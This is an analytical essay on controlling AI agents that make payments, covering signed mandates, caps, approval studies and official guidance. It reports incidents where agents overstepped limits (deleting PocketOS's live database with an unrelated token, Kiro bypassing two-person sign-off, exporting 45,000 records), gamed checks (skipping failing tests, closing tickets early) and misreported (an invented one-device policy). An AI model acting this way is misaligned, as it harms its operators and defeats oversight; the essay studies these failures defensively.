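When the monitor holds the $7,200 payment, a manager receives a request to approve it. The payment service then has to know that the payment it receives is the one she approved. A digital signature can establish this. Her software combines the exact text of the approval with a secret key to produce a code, which the payment service can verify but can't produce itself. The signed text, or payment mandate, might be:

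> Pay supplier 318 $7,200 for purchase order 881, once, before 5 p.m. on Friday.

If anyone changes the amount or the supplier, the verification fails. A copied signature is still valid, so the payment service has to enforce "once" by keeping a list of used mandates and rejecting repeats. The signature also doesn't show whether the parts arrived.

Terminal 3's payroll agent works in a similar way. Its monthly credential caps the bank transfer at the total of base salaries plus a margin. Every action passes through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware, which checks the action against the credential and blocks anything the credential doesn't allow. Salaries and account numbers stay inside that area, and the agent receives only reference codes. This is the company's own description, which IMDA published as a case study, but the principle is sound because an agent can't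 reveal an account number it has never received.

The payment service can also enforce limits without any information about the agent. The manufacturer could give the agent its own bank account and top it up to $50,000 each morning. The agent then couldn't exceed the daily limit even if the monitor's running total were wrong. Approved payments above the limit would have to come from another account.

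The log provides evidence for a contract claim and reveals problems that other controls have contained, but it doesn't stop any actions itself. Terminal 3's log includes blocked actions and can't be altered without detection. If the invoice agent tried eleven times in March to pay more than $5,000 without approval and the monitor blocked every attempt, the provider kept its scope promise, but the manufacturer would still want to know why the agent kept trying.

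### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company whose software manages bookings, payments and vehicles for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, the commercial product Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, the part of the company's system used for testing. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

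The agent found that some login details didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also be used to delete storage. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

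The volume contained both the live database and its backups, and the most recent other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had a record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

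More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS eventually got everything back. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disasters. PocketOS still lost a great deal of time and probably some goodwill.

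The agent did have a written rule. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent's later explanation, which cites an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is software for managing versions of code, so the wording didn't cover the agent's deletion of storage at a hosting company, although any engineer would have understood the point of the rule.

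A better rule, such as never deleting live data, might also have failed. According to the same explanation, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, so it didn't expect to delete any live data. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, though.

### Which layer would have stopped it

Several controls could have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse:

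| Layer | On April 24 | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent could run commands of its own choosing. | A fixed set of tools for the staging task |
| Isolation | The agent could open the file containing the access token and connect to Railway. | Blocking the file or the connection |
| Credential | The access token covered the whole Railway account. | An access token that could only change domains |
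| Approval | Nobody approved the deletion. | A request that identified the volume as the live database |
| Railway's checks | Railway deleted the volume immediately. | A delay during which PocketOS could cancel |

An approval request might easily have failed here. The agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so an engineer reviewing it during a staging task could have made the same wrong guess as the agent.

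Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the credential. Crane complains that every Railway access token gives complete control, and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already had tokens limited to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project, but he admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the tokens he describes restrict where the holder can act, and only the permissions for third-party apps seem to restrict what the holder can do there. PocketOS presumably needed to change domains on its live system, so a token limited to that system might still have been able to delete the live database.

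Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to cancel, and it has now extended that delay to requests from software. With this delay, Railway would still have accepted the agent's request, but Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could have cancelled it. The delay works whether the request comes from an agent, a script or an engineer. A manufacturer could similarly hold payments to newly added bank accounts for two days, though this could further delay overdue payments to suppliers.

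A contract that makes a provider pay only when safeguards under its own control fail would be hard to apply to this incident, because most of the missing safeguards belonged to PocketOS or Railway, not to the agent's provider.

### Can software restrain agents better than law restrains people?

Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software can restrain an AI agent more strongly than the law restrains a human one. The law relies mainly on penalties. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to honour the deal herself, lose her pay or owe damages, but she can still exceed it if she accepts the risk. The threat of a penalty doesn't deter software at all. But software needs other systems to do anything in the world, and those systems can reject its requests.

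In one example, a historian named Marla asks a shopping agent to acquire references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book priced at $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. (A real book about flies reached a similar price on Amazon in 2011.) The agent orders it, but Marla's credit card company declines the charge because it exceeds her limit. The agent can only report that it failed. For smaller mistakes, Marla can set an alert for large purchases or dispute the charge afterwards. If an agent's provider causes too many disputes, sellers and banks can stop accepting its requests.

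The credit limit in this example protects Marla less than it seems to, because it reflects what the bank thinks she can repay, not what she wants to spend. If her limit is $20,000, the agent can still buy a $15,000 book that she would never have wanted. Desai and Riedl suggest coding a spending limit into the software, which would solve this as long as someone remembers to set it.

The PocketOS deletion is a harder test because Railway's system worked as designed when it carried out a request with a valid access token. Card companies and online marketplaces have spent decades building checks against bad transactions, partly because they often bear the losses. Railway had built its interface for engineers' scripts, and its customers suffered most of the harm from a mistaken deletion.

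A human contractor would probably have hesitated to take a key from an unrelated file and use it to delete a client's storage, because she could be fired and sued. The agent had no such deterrent, so the missing software limit mattered more than it would have with a person.

Railway's response supports Desai and Riedl's argument. Within days, the company had added a delay to every deletion by every customer's agent, however badly the agent reasons. No law could make every contractor wait 48 hours before doing something irreversible. Desai and Riedl are right about limits that someone has built, but they are too optimistic about how many exist outside online shopping. They also accept that access controls don't impose duties such as loyalty, and they want developers to train models to observe those duties.

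### What people do with approval requests

Where software can't settle a question, systems usually ask a person. In August 2026, Yan tested how well this works with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's goals and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

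One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven extra ones, to the participant. The third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

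| | Approved every action | Model filtered the requests | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest extra actions. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved everything, give or take about 12 points. It was also 14.5 points lower than the filtered group's, but that difference is less certain because it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for several comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of requests, but the 13 seconds it saved in total could be due to chance.

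The rules offered little protection because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 extra actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every attempt to access private information in the simulation was an extra action, so a "never" rule there would have blocked only extra actions. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and only 10 of the 35 chose that rule.

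Puzzlingly, this group approved 67 percent of the extra actions it was asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who were asked to approve every action. Participants most inclined to refuse may have chosen "never" and so received no request, but that explains only part of the difference. For the lounge pass, 19 of the 31 people who received a request approved it. Even if the four who received no request would all have refused, the rate would have been 54 percent, against 32 percent among those asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that any request they received had already passed a check. The study can't confirm this because it didn't collect participants' reasons.

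The participants were not risking their own money, and the four broad categories limited how precise their rules could be. Yan also recruited some people directly into the rule-writing group to make it larger, although the original random sample gave a similar result. An accounts clerk with a purchase order has more information to work with than someone deciding whether a fictional traveller wants insurance.

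Even so, people who had to consider every action let through about 40 percent of the extra ones. An approval step doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the action. Under the contract, an approved payment is within the agent's scope, so a manager who approves whatever appears on her screen turns oversteps into authorized payments, and the manufacturer loses its claim against the provider.

The manufacturer should therefore decide as much as it can in advance. If a supplier isn't on the list, the monitor can refuse the payment without asking a busy manager. In the earlier example, only nine payments in March exceeded $5,000, few enough for someone to compare each with its delivery record. To reduce requests further, Yan suggests having the software detect repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient.

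Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so a provider's report of high user satisfaction with its approval screen is very weak evidence that the screen protects anyone.

### What official guidance recommends

The US standards agency, NIST, plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the plan for these "overlays" in August 2025. NIST also sought comments by February 2026 on an outline covering predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications but doesn't act on them.

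Singapore's IMDA advises giving agents narrow access and enforcing limits in software. Where a limit has to rely on a model's judgement, it advises adding monitoring or human review. The government launched this guidance in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

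An agent should also have its own identity, which the organisation can trace to a responsible person or department. Its authority should expire after a set time or session, and it shouldn't be able to pass that authority on. People generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more power than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who may pay only $2,000 couldn't authorise the invoice agent to pay $5,000. IMDA acknowledges that current access systems handle some of this badly, particularly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions or starts other agents to help it.

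IMDA advises organisations to require approval only for important, irreversible or unusual actions, and to keep each request short while making the risk clear. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action. Organisations should also track how often people reject requests and how quickly they respond. A rejection rate near zero may mean that the manager isn't reading the requests or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. The manufacturer could find out which by occasionally adding a test request that the manager should refuse.

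Dayos, a company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorts support tickets by how easily someone could reverse a mistake. An agent handles about 60 percent of them alone, mostly simple jobs such as password resets. Another 30 percent need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes and updates to live systems. Deleting a customer's live database would presumably belong in that group.

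IMDA also advises customers to ask outside providers for access keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent and a log of its tool calls. If a provider can't supply them, the customer can build its own controls or give the agent a smaller job.

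## What harm can an agent do without leaving its scope?

A fraudster phones the manufacturer, pretends to work for its supplier Alder, and persuades a clerk to change Alder's bank account on the supplier list. A week later the fraudster emails a $4,900 invoice in Alder's name, for brackets that nobody ordered. The invoice agent finds Alder on the list and pays.

The manufacturer has lost $4,900, but the agent has broken no rule and the provider has kept its scope promise. The agent read only an invoice and the supplier list, and it used supplier data to pay the invoice, as item 5 allows. The payee is a listed supplier, the amount is below $5,000, and the day's total is low. The clerk, not the agent, changed the bank details.

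The declaration lets the agent read purchase orders but doesn't require it to. Software could check a rule that every invoice must match a purchase order, and that rule would have stopped this invoice. But a fraudster who had broken into Alder's email could copy the number and amount of a genuine order and send the invoice a day before Alder did. The agent would then pay the fraudster and treat Alder's real invoice as the duplicate.

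Criminals already send fake invoices in bulk. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails that Microsoft found in early August. The attackers posed as company executives and told accounts payable staff to pay nearly $50,000, using invented correspondence and invoices from the software company ServiceNow as support. The invoice agent would have held a payment of that size for approval, but an attacker who guessed the limit could stay under it by asking for $4,900.

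### Poor work and deception

Even without a fraudster, an agent can do its permitted work badly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 documented failures of chatbots and agents. In one, an agent from Lovable, a web application builder, wrote a reversed login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nobody noticed until more than 170 applications had gone live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The agent's job was to write code, so a list of permitted tools wouldn't have prevented the error.

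People can also talk an agent into misusing the powers it has. Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers persuaded it to cut prices to zero and give away stock. It also bought a live fish. Setting prices and ordering stock were presumably part of its job, but the business still went broke. A minimum price would have prevented the giveaways, but customers could still have bargained every price down to that minimum.

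A genuine supplier can cheat too. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) simulated purchases by agents, using figures from real payments, and tested their own company's detection software on 20 kinds of fraud. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be, so checking its identity doesn't expose the fraud. When sellers charged 15 to 70 percent more than they had quoted, the software flagged 3 percent of the cases, compared with 6.5 percent of honest purchases. It did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds, though the rates are rough because there were only about 30 cases of each.

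Overcharging was hard to detect because about 15 percent of honest purchases also cost at least 15 percent more than the quote. The manufacturer can detect it more easily because its purchase orders fix the price, and software can compare that price with the amount charged. But if a supplier charges the full price and delivers cheaper brackets, the payment records will not show it.

### Permitted data and permitted messages

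Item 5 allows the invoice agent to use supplier data only for paying invoices, so most misuse would at least be a breach, even if nobody could detect it. But some bad uses still fit the wording. For example, the agent could find from past records that Birch never complains about late payment and so pay Birch last every month, which still counts as using supplier data to pay invoices.

A declaration that lists only tools and data allows much more harm. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that reconciled accounts at a financial firm. Someone phrased a request to look like routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records. The agent presumably needed access to those records for its normal work, so the access list could have been sensible.

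An agent can reveal information while refusing to share it. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated workday in an ordinary job, with colleagues played by other language models, and graded them on 566 specific things they should or shouldn't do. On tests of discretion and fairness, agents most often failed by declining to disclose a secret in words that gave it away. For example, if a salesperson asks whether Birch is about to lose its contract, an agent might reply, "I can't discuss the end of Birch's contract", which reveals that the contract is ending.

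The best-known case of a permitted message that misled someone involves Air Canada's chatbot. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight on the airline's website. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduced fare within a week and didn't get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

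In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site less reliable than another. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

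Air Canada's chatbot was meant to answer questions about fares, and no limit on its tools or topics would have made its answer to Moffatt true. Moffatt won because the airline owed its customers reasonable care in what it told them. He didn't have to show that the chatbot had exceeded any limit. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

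In a similar later case, the AI support agent for the coding product Cursor, which signed itself "Sam", told customers that a login fault was caused by a one-device policy that did not exist. Customers took the reply as official because it came through the company's support channel, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

An agent can also commit its company to something by sending a message. In one of Barres and colleagues' tasks, the agent acts as a television programming director who has to move an advertiser's show. In two of three runs, the strongest model they tested, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed, although a contract in the agent's files required that agreement. A declaration that let the agent email advertisers wouldn't have prevented the offer unless its drafter had thought to ban offers.

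### Failing to act, and acting together

When the forged invoice arrives, the agent might notice that Alder's account changed a week earlier and that the invoice cites no order. An accountant who noticed this would probably have to tell the client, but the declaration doesn't require the agent to tell anyone.

The agents in Barres and colleagues' tests failed about 18 percent of the checks on keeping people informed. More reasoning reduced such omissions, where an agent fails to do something required, by 30 percent, but it reduced failures to hold back by only 10 percent. So if providers mainly sell agents that reason longer, customers might see fewer omissions, which limits can't prevent, but nearly as many cases of agents doing things they shouldn't, which limits are meant to prevent.

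Several agents can cause a loss that none of them could have caused alone, even if each stays within its scope. Suppose the manufacturer adds a purchasing agent and a warehouse agent. The fraudster emails the purchasing agent about an "agreed reorder", and it creates a purchase order. The warehouse agent receives a fake delivery notice and records that the brackets arrived. The invoice agent then finds a matching order and delivery record, and pays.

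Companies normally split these jobs between people so that one person's mistake or dishonesty isn't enough to cause harm. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a single agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can put those separate controls under one identity. Using three agents restores the separation only if they check different evidence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 ways teams of agents fail. One is treating another agent's report of evidence as the evidence itself. Another is losing track of when an approval or its withdrawal took effect. For example, the invoice agent might pay at 3 p.m. on an approval a manager withdrew at 2 p.m.

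There is little public evidence of how often agents in real companies cause harm without leaving their scope. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that incident databases record only harms that have become public, and that companies worried about their reputations have little reason to report others.

### How much of the problem concerns limits?

The best available count of complaints comes from Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts on eight Reddit forums, published between January 2025 and June 2026 and many of them about coding, for cases in which an agent hadn't handled a task as its user expected. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. These categories involve agents exceeding their authority:

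| What the agent did | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|
| Took on work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| Acted outside its assigned role | 0.8% |
| Gave other agents too much work or power | 0.6% |

Each failure has only one category, so the shares can be added. The two largest categories make up 11.7 percent of failures, and all five make up 14.4 percent. These are shares of failures rather than posts because about a third of the posts described more than one kind of failure. The 774 failures in the two largest categories came from at most 774 posts, or 17.7 percent of the posts that reported a failure.

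The total depends on what counts as a limit. Information leaks add 2.5 percent of the failures, and violations of an explicit instruction add another 13.0 percent. Such an instruction might be a limit, such as "don't touch the database", or just a request about style. Together they bring the total to about 30 percent. Adding every departure from an agreed plan would bring it to 41 percent, though a plan mostly consists of tasks rather than limits.

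Mittal and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task, so limits would account for a smaller share of all complaints. They also warn that Reddit posts don't measure how common each failure is. In their survey of 73 experienced users, the most widely experienced failures weren't the ones that appeared most often on Reddit.

A limit would still help with some of the other failures. The largest category, at 15.4 percent, was agents that kept running without making progress. One user reported that an agent apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A spending limit would have ended that run sooner.

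Wang and colleagues' incidents suggest a larger role for boundaries. They found that in 261 of 695 incidents, or 38 percent, the system went beyond what its user had delegated. Authority outlasted its purpose in 44 incidents, but these may overlap with the 261 because incidents fell into 1.6 categories on average. Together, the two categories cover between 261 and 305 incidents, or 38 to 44 percent.

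That count uses a broad definition of a boundary. It includes a case where an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, which would more naturally count as terrible work under a contract. Public incidents also tend to be dramatic. But even the broadest of these counts is below half, so a contract that only set limits would miss most of the recorded failures.

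### Scope declarations that protect the provider

A provider that drafts the scope declaration can also choose limits that mainly protect itself. The simplest way is to write a scope so broad that almost nothing breaches it:

> The Agent may take any action that assists with the processing of invoices.

Under this clause, emailing a supplier, changing the supplier's bank account and paying $40,000 without approval could all be within scope. The provider could confidently promise that its agent would never exceed that scope.

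A very narrow scope can protect the provider just as well. Suppose the provider sets the approval limit at $200, and 1,400 of the manufacturer's 2,000 monthly invoices exceed it. At two minutes each, the approvals take about 47 hours a month, so the manufacturer soon raises the limit to $10,000 on a settings page. If the agent then pays a forged invoice for $9,000, the provider can point out that it recommended $200 and the manufacturer raised it. If the manufacturer instead keeps the $200 limit and its staff approve everything in batches, the provider can point out that they approved the forged invoice.

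The customer may not object to the narrow scope at first. In Mittal and colleagues' study, agents asking for unnecessary permission accounted for only 1.2 percent of the failures, and survey participants rated this among the least serious problems.

The manufacturer can test a draft before signing by applying each limit to last year's payments. A limit far above the largest payment offers little protection, and the manufacturer will end up loosening one that would have held 70 percent of payments. The contract could also require the provider to explain its proposed limits in writing and to warn the manufacturer about the risks of any change. It should say that loosening a limit doesn't excuse the provider's faults. If the manufacturer raises a limit and the agent then misreads a $900 invoice and pays $9,000, the higher limit made the loss possible, but the provider is still responsible for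 the misreading.

### Promises of care and minimum quality

A care promise could cover the forged invoice even though the agent stayed within its scope. A reasonable provider of invoice software knows about this kind of fraud and would probably check for a purchase order and a recent change of bank account. If the provider made neither check, the manufacturer has a good argument. But the manufacturer might need an expert to say what a reasonable provider would have done, and that could easily cost more than $4,900.

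The parties can make the promise cheaper to enforce by listing some of the steps that care requires:

> The Provider will: (a) match each invoice with a purchase order and a delivery record before the Agent pays it; (b) hold the first payment to any account that has changed in the past 30 days; (c) test the Agent on at least 200 invoices, including forged ones, before changing its model; and (d) investigate any wrong payment within two working days of a report.

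Software can enforce the first two steps, and records can show whether the provider took the others. A general duty of care should still cover problems that nobody listed. In the Lovable case, a careful provider would have tested the login check as a visitor without an account, whether or not a contract required it.

Whether an agent meets a minimum quality target depends heavily on the target's definitions. If a payment is "correct" when it matches the invoice, the $4,900 payment to the fraudster counts as a success. If the manufacturer must also have ordered and received the goods, the payment counts as an error, but someone has to do the extra work of checking the order and delivery.

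Targets can also distort the work. One Reddit user's company measured a support agent on how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Another user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it set them to be skipped. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 cases in which code written by agents passed its tests but didn't achieve its security purpose. In 82 of them, the main fault was something the agent had left out. Agents often made cosmetic changes, such as renaming variables, but left the dangerous code unchanged.

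An invoice agent could reach 99 percent accuracy by paying the easy invoices and leaving the difficult ones unpaid. The accuracy target should therefore cover every valid invoice that is due, including those the agent hasn't paid.

### Approvals and a duty to report

If every irreversible action required approval, a person would have to approve all 2,000 payments a month, because a bank transfer is usually hard to reverse. Bristows suggests matching the approval requirement to the consequences of the action, but by that standard $4,900 is a routine amount. A better trigger for this fraud is the recent change of bank account, which might affect only a few payments a month. The approver would also have to phone Alder on a number the manufacturer already had, because someone who looked only at the request would see a listed supplier and a plausible amount.

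It is also hard to list every irreversible action in advance. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while exploring a booking system, removed another member from a waitlist to find out what it could do. The agent couldn't restore the person's place when its user asked it to. This seemingly minor removal affected someone who had nothing to do with the agent.

An approval step can also fail when the agent has inherited a person's authority. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, acquired an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The invoice agent's login should therefore not be able to approve anything.

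Human review costs too much for tiny payments. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, so a $1 review costs 143 times as much as the payment. They calculate that above about $0.50 per payment, undetected fraud costs more than the reviews. Most supplier invoices are far larger than that, so the manufacturer can afford to check suspicious ones.

Someone first has to notice that an invoice is suspicious. The contract could make this part of the agent's job:

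> The Agent will hold any invoice that appears inconsistent with the Customer's records, and will tell both people named in Schedule D why.

Applying the word "appears" takes judgement, but the manufacturer can test the agent by sending it forged invoices mixed with genuine ones. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a similar test with 60 invoices. It scores how many faulty invoices the screening software flags, how often its decisions are right, whether it identifies the type of fault, and whether its explanation gives a reviewer enough detail to act. The first measure isn't enough alone, because software that flags every invoice would score perfectly on it.

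An agent that catches 57 of 60 forged invoices in a test might still miss between about 1 and 14 percent of similar forgeries in the long run. A provider could reasonably promise that the agent will catch 90 percent in an agreed test, but not that it will catch every forgery.

Asking a second model whether everything looks right is unlikely to solve the problem. Barres and colleagues had five models judge whether the agent had handled each of 446 of the simulated workdays well. Four of the five flagged only 22 to 38 percent of the workdays the agent had failed. In 47 percent of the lapses they let through, the models didn't mention the lapse in their explanations, and in 39 percent they described what the agent had done and judged it acceptable. A model given the specific checks matched the reviewers' agreed verdicts about 98 percent of the time. So a duty to report will probably work better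 if the contract lists particular warning signs, such as a changed account, a missing order or a price above the agreed one.

### What a cap can guarantee

A cap limits the loss even if every other protection fails. If the invoice agent can pay $50,000 a day without approval, and the manufacturer takes three days to discover a fraud and stop the agent, the direct loss from those payments is at most

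$50,000 × 3 = $150,000.

A fraudster could come close to this by sending ten $4,900 invoices a day for three days, for a total of $147,000. The limit applies whether the loss comes from fraud, a misread invoice or a faulty model update.

This assumes that the cap counts pending payments, that the agent can't change it, and that nobody approves a fraudulent payment above it. The contract's day runs from midnight to midnight, so a three-day fraud from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday would fall on four dates, and the agent could pay out $200,000. A limit of $50,000 in any 24-hour period would bring the maximum back to $150,000.

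The cap also has to cover all the manufacturer's agents together. If the manufacturer runs four payment agents and each has its own $50,000 limit, the maximum is $600,000.

The manufacturer can lower the maximum by detecting problems sooner. If someone compares each day's payments with the orders that evening and can stop the agent at once, the maximum falls to $50,000. Halving the daily cap instead would lower it only to $75,000 and send more payments to a manager for approval.

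A cap protects much less against slow fraud. One forged $4,900 invoice a week would stay far below the daily limit but add up to $254,800 over a year. The cap also doesn't determine who bears the loss. If the agent has broken no rule and the provider has taken reasonable care, the manufacturer probably pays for all of it.

Some losses don't pass through the payment tool. The 45,000 customer records left the financial firm in a single export, and no limit on payments would have reduced the damage. A limit on how many records an agent can open would help, but the manufacturer could still lose a valuable supplier over one message containing Birch's prices. Lost trust is also hard to cap, as when Cursor's customers cancelled their subscriptions over a policy that didn't exist. Failing to pay can also cause a large loss. If an agent leaves a $3,000 invoice unpaid and the supplier stops delivering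 a part the production line needs, the manufacturer could lose a week's output.
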